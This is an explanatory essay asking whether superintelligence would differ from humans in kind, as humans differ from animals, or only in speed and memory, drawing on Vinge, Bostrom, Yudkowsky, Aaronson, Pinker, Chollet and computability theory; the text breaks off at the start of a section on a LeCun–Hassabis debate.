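# Is superintelligence a further step beyond humans, as humans are beyond animals, or a bounded gain within one class of universal minds?

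## What are the two models of superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a mind, most often imagined as a computer program, that would far exceed humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Machines already beat people at many particular tasks, but this alone tells us little about what such a mind would be like. Writers on the subject disagree about how much it could differ from a human mind and, above all, about what kind of difference it would be. Two broad answers have competed since the 1990s.

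One is the extension model, in which a superintelligence would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals. A dog may know its owners' house well, in some respects better than they do, but it can't be taught what a mortgage is. If the extension model is right, a superintelligence would likewise have thoughts that we couldn't be taught to understand.

The other is the bounded-step model, the view that humans already belong to the most general class of minds, so further gains are in speed, memory and knowledge, not in kind. Its defenders often start from computers. An old laptop is far slower than a new supercomputer, but either can run any program the other can, given enough memory and time. For this reason, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that future AIs could be as far beyond our comprehension as we are beyond a dog's. "Bounded"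 refers to the kind of difference, not its size. The model allows for a machine that thinks like a person but ten thousand times faster, with perfect recall of every book ever printed, and such a machine might still come to control the world.

### Where the comparison with animals comes from

The discussion starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating growth in ability as AI systems improve AI systems. His definition is compatible with both models. It compares the machine with a single person, so a machine could meet it by being faster than any person, or by holding more in memory,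 without ever having a thought that a person could not follow.

The comparison with animals comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the singularity, a point past which our models of the world stop working. Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word earlier to describe technological progress in general, but Vinge tied it to the arrival of superhuman minds. He wrote that the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from "the lower animals".

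Vinge's reasoning at that point is about speed. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests variations in the world itself. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the same sort of simulation faster still. Taken alone, this gives no reason to expect thoughts that humans could not have, since a person might eventually have run the same simulation. Vinge recognises this later in the paper, where he separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind at a higher clock speed, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly expects it would not. He also admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so the more important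 half of his distinction rests largely on the analogy with animals.

Vinge has stated the claim at different strengths. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he guessed that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. But when he summarized the starting points of his position that year, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much weaker than claiming that the progress would be incomprehensible, and someone who holds the bounded-step model could accept most of it.

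Hal Finney, who opened that debate, doubted that posthuman minds would be completely unpredictable to us, even if they were as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and roaches thrive by living with us. Insects presumably understand nothing, but their inborn behaviour amounts to a crude model of humans that works for the few things that matter to them. We might likewise predict some of what posthuman minds did, at the level of detail we could use.

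Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the singularity to a wider public. In Aaronson's summary, Kurzweil extends exponential trends in computing and other fields and concludes that by about 2045 people will be able to transcend biology and upload their brains to computers. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years, while a "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours. He still thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest analogy for what was coming. The speed of the change is a separate question from the kind of mind it produces, so a person can accept the extension model and expect a slow transition.

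The best-known picture of the extension model is a line in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein sit close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the step from chimpanzee to modern human was a kind that can happen only once. He argues that humans went from having neither symbolic language nor cumulative technology to having both, and that later improvements, however large, refine what already exists.

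### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the meanings of "smarter" into three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, illustrates them with bakers. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is good at jobs that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. Companies and academic fields are modest collective intelligences, but EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on Bostrom's book, reserves the name for a system whose overall performance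 across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans, not just faster or in greater numbers, and can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom illustrates this with the gap between humans and other animals, and the gap between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it.

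Vinge's weak superhumanity is roughly speed superintelligence, and his strong superhumanity is roughly quality superintelligence. Both models allow for speed and collective superintelligence, but they differ over quality superintelligence. A machine that could keep ten thousand variables in mind would do things no unaided person can do in practice. Proponents of the bounded-step model attribute this to memory and think a person could do the same things with notes and a few extra lifetimes, while proponents of the extension model think some tasks would remain out of reach even then.

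Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others. If quality superintelligence is possible, a human-like mind running fast enough could eventually design it, whatever its own limits. So the bounded-step model holds only if no higher kind of mind can be built, however capable human minds are.

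### Finite automata, Turing machines and universality

Much of the case for the bounded-step model comes from the theory of computation, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve by following rules. The simplest machine in the theory is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing through locks it again. More elaborate automata read a string of symbols one at a time, and the current state and the symbol just read determine the next state.

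A machine with a finite number of states cannot correctly check whether the brackets balance in every string. In (()()) every opening bracket has a partner, while in (() one is left over. Suppose an automaton with ten states reads runs of opening brackets of every length from one to eleven. There are eleven runs and only ten states, so at least two runs, say those of four and seven, must leave it in the same state. Its state is its only memory, so from then on it responds identically to the same input. If four closing brackets follow each run, the shorter string balances and the longer one does not, but the automaton gives the same output for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding states doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works for a machine with a million states and a million and one runs.

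A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, also has a finite set of rules, but it has an unlimited memory tape on which it can write and erase while moving in either direction. To check whether brackets balance, it moves right to the first closing bracket and crosses it out, then moves left to the nearest remaining opening bracket and crosses that out too. It repeats this until no closing brackets remain. The string does not balance if a closing bracket has no partner or if any opening brackets are left at the end. The same few rules work for brackets nested to any depth, though deeper nesting takes more tape and time.

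The tape lets the machine solve more problems, but further improvements do not. Engineers can add a second tape or replace the tape with a two-dimensional sheet. They can let the machine jump straight to any cell, toss coins, follow many branches at once or use quantum effects. Some of these changes make it faster, in certain cases perhaps enormously faster, but the plain machine can still solve every problem that the improved one can. A well-known intermediate case is a machine whose only extra memory is a stack, a pile of symbols of which it sees only the top one. It can check whether brackets match, but it can't do some other jobs that a Turing machine can. A second stack gives it the full power of a Turing machine, and adding more stacks doesn't let it solve any more problems.

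It ends because these machines can imitate one another. Turing showed that a single machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then carry out the same steps. Computational universality is the ability to simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers have this ability, except that their memory is finite, and so does a patient person with a rule book and enough paper. There are problems that none of them can solve. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop running. Mathematicians can define imaginary machines that are simply given such answers, but nobody knows how to build one. Most computer scientists believe that nobody ever will, though this is a well-supported conjecture about the physical world, not a theorem.

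### Three ceilings

Turing's result concerns what machines can compute, but arguments about superintelligence often move from it to conclusions about other limits. It helps to distinguish three ceilings. The ceiling on computation limits which problems a system can solve, however long it takes. The ceiling on understanding limits which ideas it can grasp. The ceiling on performance limits how well it can do a task with the time and data it has.

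Chess illustrates the difference between the two models. The game is finite, so a program could in principle find perfect play by exhaustive search, and so could a clerk who carried out the program's instructions by hand. The clerk and the fastest supercomputer therefore have the same ceiling on what they can compute. In practice, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could look at billions of positions, as Finney remarked in the 1998 debate. A clerk who examined one position a minute would need about 1,900 years to get through a single billion, and might then choose a move without understanding why it was good.

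The best possible performance at a task depends partly on the task. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no mind can do better. Nor can any mind predict a fair coin toss better than chance without information about the toss. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance is called headroom, and it differs from task to task. Vinding considers it small in chess. The highest human rating is 2882, estimates for the best possible player are around 3600, and a beginner is some 2,500 points below the champion. Although a 700-point gap is small compared with the range of human skill, it means the human champion would be expected to lose nearly every game against the best possible player, scoring about 1.5 percent of the points available in a match.

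A person can therefore accept that humans have reached the ceiling on computation but deny that they have reached the other two. This is the extension model, and it is consistent with Turing's work. On this view, a human with endless paper and unlimited time could solve exactly the same problems as a superintelligence, but some ideas are too large for a human to hold in mind at once, and human performance is far below the best possible.

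Other combinations of the two models are also coherent. The physicist David Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, beings that can in principle create or understand any explanation, and one could agree with him while expecting machines to outperform people at every job. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, also thinks that humans can understand much about minds far more capable than their own, but for a different reason. He holds that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind.

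To argue from Turing machines that humans are at the top, one must add a premise for each of the other ceilings. For performance, the premise must be that speed and memory make little difference, which the example of the clerk refutes. For understanding, it must be that grasping an idea comes down to carrying out some computation, however slowly and with whatever aids. That premise is much harder to judge, because nobody has defined understanding as exactly as Turing defined computation.

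## Why expect minds as far above humans as humans are above other animals?

Without an exact definition of understanding, nobody can prove that some ideas lie beyond human reach, or that none do. Defenders of the extension model argue from history instead. A gap like the one they predict has already opened once, between apes and humans, and they think it could open again. Pieced together from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others, their argument has four premises:

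1. The human brain differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's, but the difference had enormous effects.
2. The human brain is probably far from the best possible mind.
3. Engineers can build minds without the limits that evolution faced.
4. A mind well beyond the human brain would have abilities that humans lack altogether, as humans have abilities that chimpanzees lack altogether.

If all four are true, engineers could build minds that stand to humans roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees.

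A supporter of the bounded-step model can accept the first three premises, since they could be true even if better minds were only faster and larger. The two models differ on the premise about new abilities, which has weaker evidence than the others.

### A small change with large effects

Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, according to *general intelligence*, an entry on the website LessWrong. Yet humans can learn a far wider range of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

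In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the change as crossing a threshold. They note that chimpanzees don't do even mediocre science. The brains of the two species are biologically similar, but human abilities seem to have grown suddenly at some point after the lineages separated. By "human-level intelligence" Yudkowsky and Soares mean the quality that lets humans build and maintain a technological civilization.

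Supporters of the bounded-step model also accept this threshold. Vinding objects that humans have already crossed it and nobody can cross it again. One jump is good evidence that modest changes in a brain can have enormous effects, but only weak evidence that another jump will follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect more to come because they think generality has degrees. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, also from the supplement, they compare Deep Blue, which could play chess but not checkers, with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. The algorithms behind AlphaGo could also play excellent chess and excel at Atari video games. Humans are much more general still, but they deny that human intelligence is universal, because people can't learn to match the best chess programs within the time limits of a game. However, that example only concerns what people can do in a limited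 time, which is not in dispute.

Yudkowsky draws a line from mouse to Einstein to correct how we usually picture intelligence. We deal socially only with other humans, so we imagine a scale with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he argues that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart and that they are very close together on the line, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus, a cerebellum and so on.

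He gave a genetic reason for this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a new mental ability needs ten parts, and half the population carries the genes for each part. Only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, so Einstein can't have had much of it that other people lacked.

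When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the line at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Both men may have been correct, because Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs and Hofstadter was probably thinking of what the brains achieve. How widely people differ in achievement depends on the task. If small changes in design can have enormous effects, as the first premise states, then the distance between two designs is a poor guide to how much their achievements differ.

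Yudkowsky places Jupiter-sized brains and superminds from science fiction beyond Einstein on a scale of intelligence, and he concedes that arguing from such examples is a fallacy. The examples help readers imagine minds beyond Einstein's, but they don't give a reason to believe in them.

### Limits on the evolved brain

Some of those reasons come from the brain's history. Bostrom writes that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", in a passage Pollock quotes in his notes on *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were ideally suited to it. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains gradually, and civilization could start as soon as one species was just clever enough. Evolution has had little time to improve the brain further in the few thousand years since then.

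This is a good reason to doubt that humans are the best possible thinkers, but it doesn't favour the extension model in particular. The first general-purpose computers were barely good enough to work, yet they were already as universal as modern ones. If minds have a threshold of generality, the first species to cross it might likewise be slow and forgetful but still have the same kind of mind as whatever comes later.

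In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson sees no reason to think that the human brain has come anywhere near the physical limit on intelligence. He was replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted that anything like superintelligence could physically exist. Aaronson points out that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the adult has to carry the brain around, and the body can supply only so much energy. He adds that evolution did not select the brain for algebraic number theory, or for anything else that had no survival value for our ancestors.

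Yudkowsky makes a similar point with arithmetic. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions of firing synapses. He compares Einstein doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of jelly.

Evolution also has to proceed by small changes. Yudkowsky points out in his MIRI reply that it never gave animals wheels or steel bones, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, whereas engineers build cars and skyscrapers. The designers of an artificial mind could use more components than a skull can hold, and they could edit its software or copy it as often as they liked. Bostrom lists these and other advantages in the chapter that *Superintelligence 5* summarises. Most of them amount to more speed, more memory or more copies, which fit the bounded-step model. Redesigning the software is different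 because it might produce a new kind of thinking.

Someone can accept all this without accepting the extension model. Aaronson, for example, thinks the brain is far from the physical limit on performance, but in 2008 he doubted the comparison with dogs, which is about what humans could come to understand.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Pinker thinks the basic mistake in the argument so far is treating intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of. In the first round of his debate with Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and Pinker expected AI to bring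 "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

Aaronson conceded he had no definition of general intelligence, but he described a program he thought nearly everyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Einstein would have said, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. With thousands of such programs, based on many great thinkers, AIs would outclass humans "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

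Pinker was unimpressed, partly because Einstein was brilliant only at some things. He also thought speed would help less than Aaronson supposed, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only about ten units more complex in the same time. Discovery depends on looking in the right places, which requires better thinking rather than faster thinking, and on experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for looking in the right places, and would have the extra speed as well.

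Pinker's remark about search lends some support to the extension model, though he didn't intend it to. If the quality of a search matters so much more than its speed, a mind better than Einstein at choosing where to look could find theories that a faster Einstein would in practice never reach. Pinker would deny that a single skill at choosing where to look works for every subject, but the extension model could still hold if each subject needed its own.

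The debate then turned to intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise with a statistic called the general factor, or g. Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people. The writer Sarah Constantin asked whether it might therefore measure something that continues well past the cleverest person who has ever lived, even if not to infinity. In her favour, g accounts for a large share of the differences in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex.

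Pinker replied that g resembles the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems, so one number can summarise them fairly well, but it doesn't explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if very high test scores were enough for superintelligence, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. The evolutionary anthropologists Scott-Phillips and Barton raise a related objection to research on how intelligence evolved. They argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that it doesn't justify conclusions about the nature or evolution of the processes behind it.

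Pinker's argument is stronger on this point. Psychologists calculate g from differences among people, so an ability that everybody had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, however important the ability was. Whatever separates all humans from all chimpanzees could therefore have almost no effect on g. Even if g does continue upward, a mind with more of it would be more exceptional in the way that exceptional people already are, and not necessarily another step like the one from ape to human. Aaronson's preferred picture of superintelligence, a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in insight as much as he exceeded the average person, has the same limitation, because an ordinary student can learn von Neumann's proofs with enough help, which no chimpanzee can do.

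The most thorough recent criticism of the single scale is *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). They imagine dividing all thinking into types of task, giving each type a weight, and combining a system's scores into a single number. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Possible goals and environments are so many and so varied that no fact about the world settles which weights are right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject treating human abilities as the standard. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they might score poorly if the standard were what a dolphin can do in the sea.

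Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than humans at others, sometimes within a single subject. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, that mistake would place the system well below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which fools people without showing that they lack general intelligence. They think a system with this mixed profile is much more likely than one that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task.

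Their argument undermines the use of Yudkowsky's line to measure intelligence. If no number represents intelligence, nobody can say that a machine is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and, according to The New Atlantis, considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a mind that beats another at every task ranks higher however we weight the tasks. The weights affect the ranking only when each mind is better at something.

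### Is intelligence tied to its situation?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised to a situation, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A brain also achieves little without a suitable upbringing and culture, as shown by children who grow up outside human society and never acquire normal human abilities. Improving the brain alone would therefore be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

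Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than chance when its results are averaged across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has little bearing on the real world. In his example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, then a thousand heads in a row are no reason to expect another, and no method of prediction can help. Unlike the real world, most of the possible worlds that the theorem averages over are patternless in this way.

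In a world with patterns, some prediction methods are more general than others. A method that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, but it misses patterns in the order of the tosses. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's probability for heads approaches one-third, while a person soon predicts nearly every toss correctly.

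Solomonoff induction is even more general. It is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Yudkowsky's ordering is a fair answer to the claim that every intelligence is equally specialised, and it places humans below the top. But nobody can build a Solomonoff inductor, because it would need more computing power than any ordinary computer could have. The ordering leaves open whether anyone could build a machine more general than a human.

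Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon. Differences within a species, he argued, are small compared with the differences possible between minds. Chollet's more general claim was that environment limits every intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this was true of mice too, and it didn't stop humans from being much smarter than mice.

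The chimpanzee comparison works well against any argument that would also have ruled out humans. It works less well against Chollet's point about upbringing and culture, because humans owe much of their lead over apes to culture. Yudkowsky replied with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that started without any record of human games and passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. One possible reason is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could check its progress entirely on a computer, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment.

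### The argument without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest their case on a single scale. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also from the supplement to their book, they imagine a brother and sister with different talents. It may be hard to say who is smarter if he composes better music and she writes better novels, but it would be silly to insist they are equals if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand. Their warning about AI requires only that machines eventually surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise argues that intelligence only needs to exist in the "normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

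Strange intelligence is compatible with a gap this large. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is also uneven. Chimpanzees have better working memory, as Vinding notes, and can apparently beat people at some maze video games, but few people conclude that the two species are equally intelligent. A machine could likewise make absurd mistakes about strawberries and still be far ahead of us in engineering or strategy.

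The extension model, however, requires more than a practical lead. Its premises about the small change from apes, the unfinished human brain and the freedom of engineers don't depend on a scale of higher and lower minds. But once "higher" no longer has a fixed meaning, proponents of the model have to specify which new abilities they mean, or at least which kinds of problem those abilities would solve.

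In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom suggests that there may be problems whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody can solve them piece by piece and check each step. Such problems might require concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use effectively. He mentions some kinds of strategy, art and science as candidates, and speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it. On that view, even the greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. Bostrom admits that we can't see clearly what all these problems are. Philosophy might also have progressed slowly for other reasons, such as some of its questions having no answer.

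Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example of how minds can learn differently, though they use it to explain generality, not to prove that minds above ours exist. Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising a route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and could help design the streets of another town. Memorising a thousand more routes wouldn't give Alice that ability. The extension model is right only if some way of thinking goes beyond Beth's map in the way the map goes beyond Alice's routes, and humans could not learn it even with notes, computers and unlimited time.

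## Does computational universality put humans at the top?

The theory of computation gives a reason to doubt that any such way of thinking exists. Aaronson uses it in *The Singularity Is Far* to object to the idea that future AIs will be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs.

People who think superintelligence would be a further step beyond humans usually reason that because humans are far beyond dogs, something else could be equally far beyond humans. Aaronson tests the same reasoning on machines. Turing machines are far beyond finite automata, so there should be machines equally far beyond Turing machines. We know the reasoning fails here, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. One large step up therefore doesn't guarantee another, and the step from dog to human could also be the last of its kind.

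Aaronson accepts that machines could be impressive. He allows for a human who thinks ten thousand times as fast as we do, and says we could understand the history such minds made only by playing it in "extreme slow motion". At that difference in speed, a person would need about 27 years to go through one day of the fast mind's thoughts.

Aaronson's argument works as an objection to the comparison with dogs. It needs only one case in which a large step can't be repeated, and computing provides one. To show that humans are at the top, he would also have to show two things that he doesn't defend in the post. The first is that minds differ in kind only where computers do, and the second is that the line between dogs and humans is the line between finite automata and Turing machines.

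Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson recalled making a similar estimate in a 2009 podcast and admitted he should have taken seriously the prospect of AI transforming civilization within a decade or so.

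The argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on the forecast, because it concerns which machines are possible, not when anyone will build them. But Aaronson's diagnosis of his mistake was that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who expected a dramatic change. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that no higher kind of mind is possible just because the comparison with dogs doesn't show that one is.

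### Problems beyond any computer

Aaronson's ceiling applies to machines that somebody could build. Mathematicians also study problems above it, which they sort into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. Turing's problem of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input is on the lowest level. If the program does stop, we can confirm it by running the program and waiting. A harder problem is whether there is any input on which the program runs for ever. Even with a device that could always tell us whether a program stops on a given input, we might have to check infinitely many inputs before answering no. Each level contains problems harder than any on the levels below, and there is no highest level.

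In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann (2012) tries to place human minds in this hierarchy. He considers a Turing machine a poor model of a mind because it receives all its input at the start and follows fixed rules until it stops. A living thing takes in new information all the time, has no set stopping point, and leaves descendants that may work differently from it. Wiedermann therefore models a single mind as a finite automaton that turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of actions. He models a lineage as an infinite sequence of these automata, each keeping some of the states of the one before, much as one generation passes information to the next.

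The infinite sequence gives the model its extra power, because no program has to generate it. Suppose we number all the programs that run without input. The tenth automaton in the sequence could contain a table showing which of the first ten programs eventually stop, the eleventh a table for the first eleven, and so on. Every table is finite, so each automaton could exist. The whole sequence then contains the answer for every program, although no Turing machine can compute all of those answers.

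Wiedermann concludes from this model that minds can in principle solve more problems than Turing machines, and that there is an infinite hierarchy of minds, with levels above the human one. He argues that human-level intelligence lies no higher than the class Σ2, which contains the problem of deciding whether a program runs for ever on some input. The difficulty of some problems in this class grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not solve them or produce a superintelligence. Unlike Aaronson, who holds that there is nothing higher to reach, Wiedermann holds that there are endless higher levels but that faster computers can't reach them.

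The argument is weak where it moves from the model to actual humans. Wiedermann himself warns that a model can be more powerful than the thing it represents. A Turing machine can model a bacterium, but this doesn't give the bacterium an unlimited tape. The same warning applies to his infinite sequence. Only finitely many human generations have existed, and a finite sequence of finite automata can do no more than one large finite automaton. There is also no evidence that our ancestors passed down the answers to uncomputable problems.

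Even if Wiedermann is right about humans, his result limits superintelligence in a sense that few people use. He requires a superintelligence to solve problems on a higher level of the hierarchy, but a machine could outdo every scientist and general without solving any uncomputable problem.

### Why universality explains so little

The physicist Stephen Wolfram drew a broader conclusion than Aaronson's. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he proposed the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple carries out computations of the same sophistication. If Wolfram is right, human brains already have the greatest possible computational sophistication, and a superintelligence could only equal it.

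However, the principle puts processes such as fluid turbulence and the weather at the top alongside humans. It is also a conjecture, supported mainly by Wolfram's experiments with simple programs, not a theorem like Turing's.

One of those simple programs, Rule 110, shows how little universality requires. It starts with a row of black and white cells and updates them all at every step. A cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it becomes white. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that a long enough row with the right starting pattern can carry out any computation.

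Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also be universal. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected one to an external memory and showed that it could simulate a universal Turing machine without being retrained. The model only had to follow a short list of instructions reliably while a simple program moved text between it and the memory.

Rule 110, which only updates a row of black and white cells, is universal, so universality can't explain why people understand mortgages. It is also unlikely to be the difference between people and dogs. A dog's cortex alone has hundreds of millions of neurons, and nothing in the theory of computation suggests that a network of that size is too simple to be universal.

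Defenders of the bounded-step model can reply that the relevant difference between humans and other animals is in what they can learn. People can learn to follow an arbitrary rule book, and they came up with the idea themselves. Nobody can teach a dog to do this, though the neurons of a dog, or even an ant, could perhaps form a universal computer if someone wired them suitably. On this view, humans are universal learners, able in time to learn anything that any mind could learn.

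Universal learning is a more plausible account of what humans have, but Turing's theorem no longer supports the claim. Nobody has defined a universal learner precisely enough to prove that humans are one or that nothing could be better. Nor is it clear where the threshold lies. Some adults never master decimals despite years of teaching. If universal learning is all or nothing, either these adults lack it or they would succeed with more time and better lessons. If it comes in degrees, even the best mathematicians may not have reached the highest. Defenders usually say that slow learners would succeed eventually, but nobody can test this beyond a human lifetime.

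### How much time, and how much paper?

The equivalence between people and computers also depends on having unlimited time. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A person doing one operation a second nonstop would need about 6 × 10^17 years, more than forty million times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive divided the work perfectly, they would need about 80 million years. Aaronson's human at ten thousand times our speed would need over 60 trillion years working alone.

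Nobody would train GPT-4 by hand. People built computers to do it, and it's reasonable to count the result as a human achievement. But counting it that way makes the bounded-step model's claim less clear. If humans count as able to solve any problem that a machine they built can solve, that includes anything a superintelligence they built can solve. The claim would then be true by definition, even if no human could follow a single step of the solution.

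Memory is a more basic problem. A brain has a limited size, so it can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states. Wiedermann cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store at most about 10^31 bits. That is far more than anyone needs to remember, but a machine with finitely many states is a finite automaton. Strictly speaking, then, the human brain and every computer are in the same class as the turnstile. Aaronson's argument puts people in the class of Turing machines only if we ignore this limit.

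For some purposes, there is good reason to ignore the limits of human memory. A person who knows how to match brackets can use blank paper as extra memory to match longer strings, and can match longer ones still with more paper, all without changing the rules they follow. A turnstile can do nothing with the paper because it doesn't have the right rules. In this respect, people are more like Turing machines than like turnstiles.

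As far as anyone knows, a dog gains nothing from blank paper either. So the idealisation does identify something that people have and dogs lack, though a language model with an external memory has it too. But it works only by ignoring limits on time and memory, which are two of the main ways in which a superintelligence would differ from us. It supports the conclusion that humans and superintelligences could carry out the same procedures, but not that they would accomplish similar things.

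### Are humans specialised or general?

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about how much we can learn from this idealisation. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then leaving the technology company Meta, and Hassabis headed Google DeepMind.

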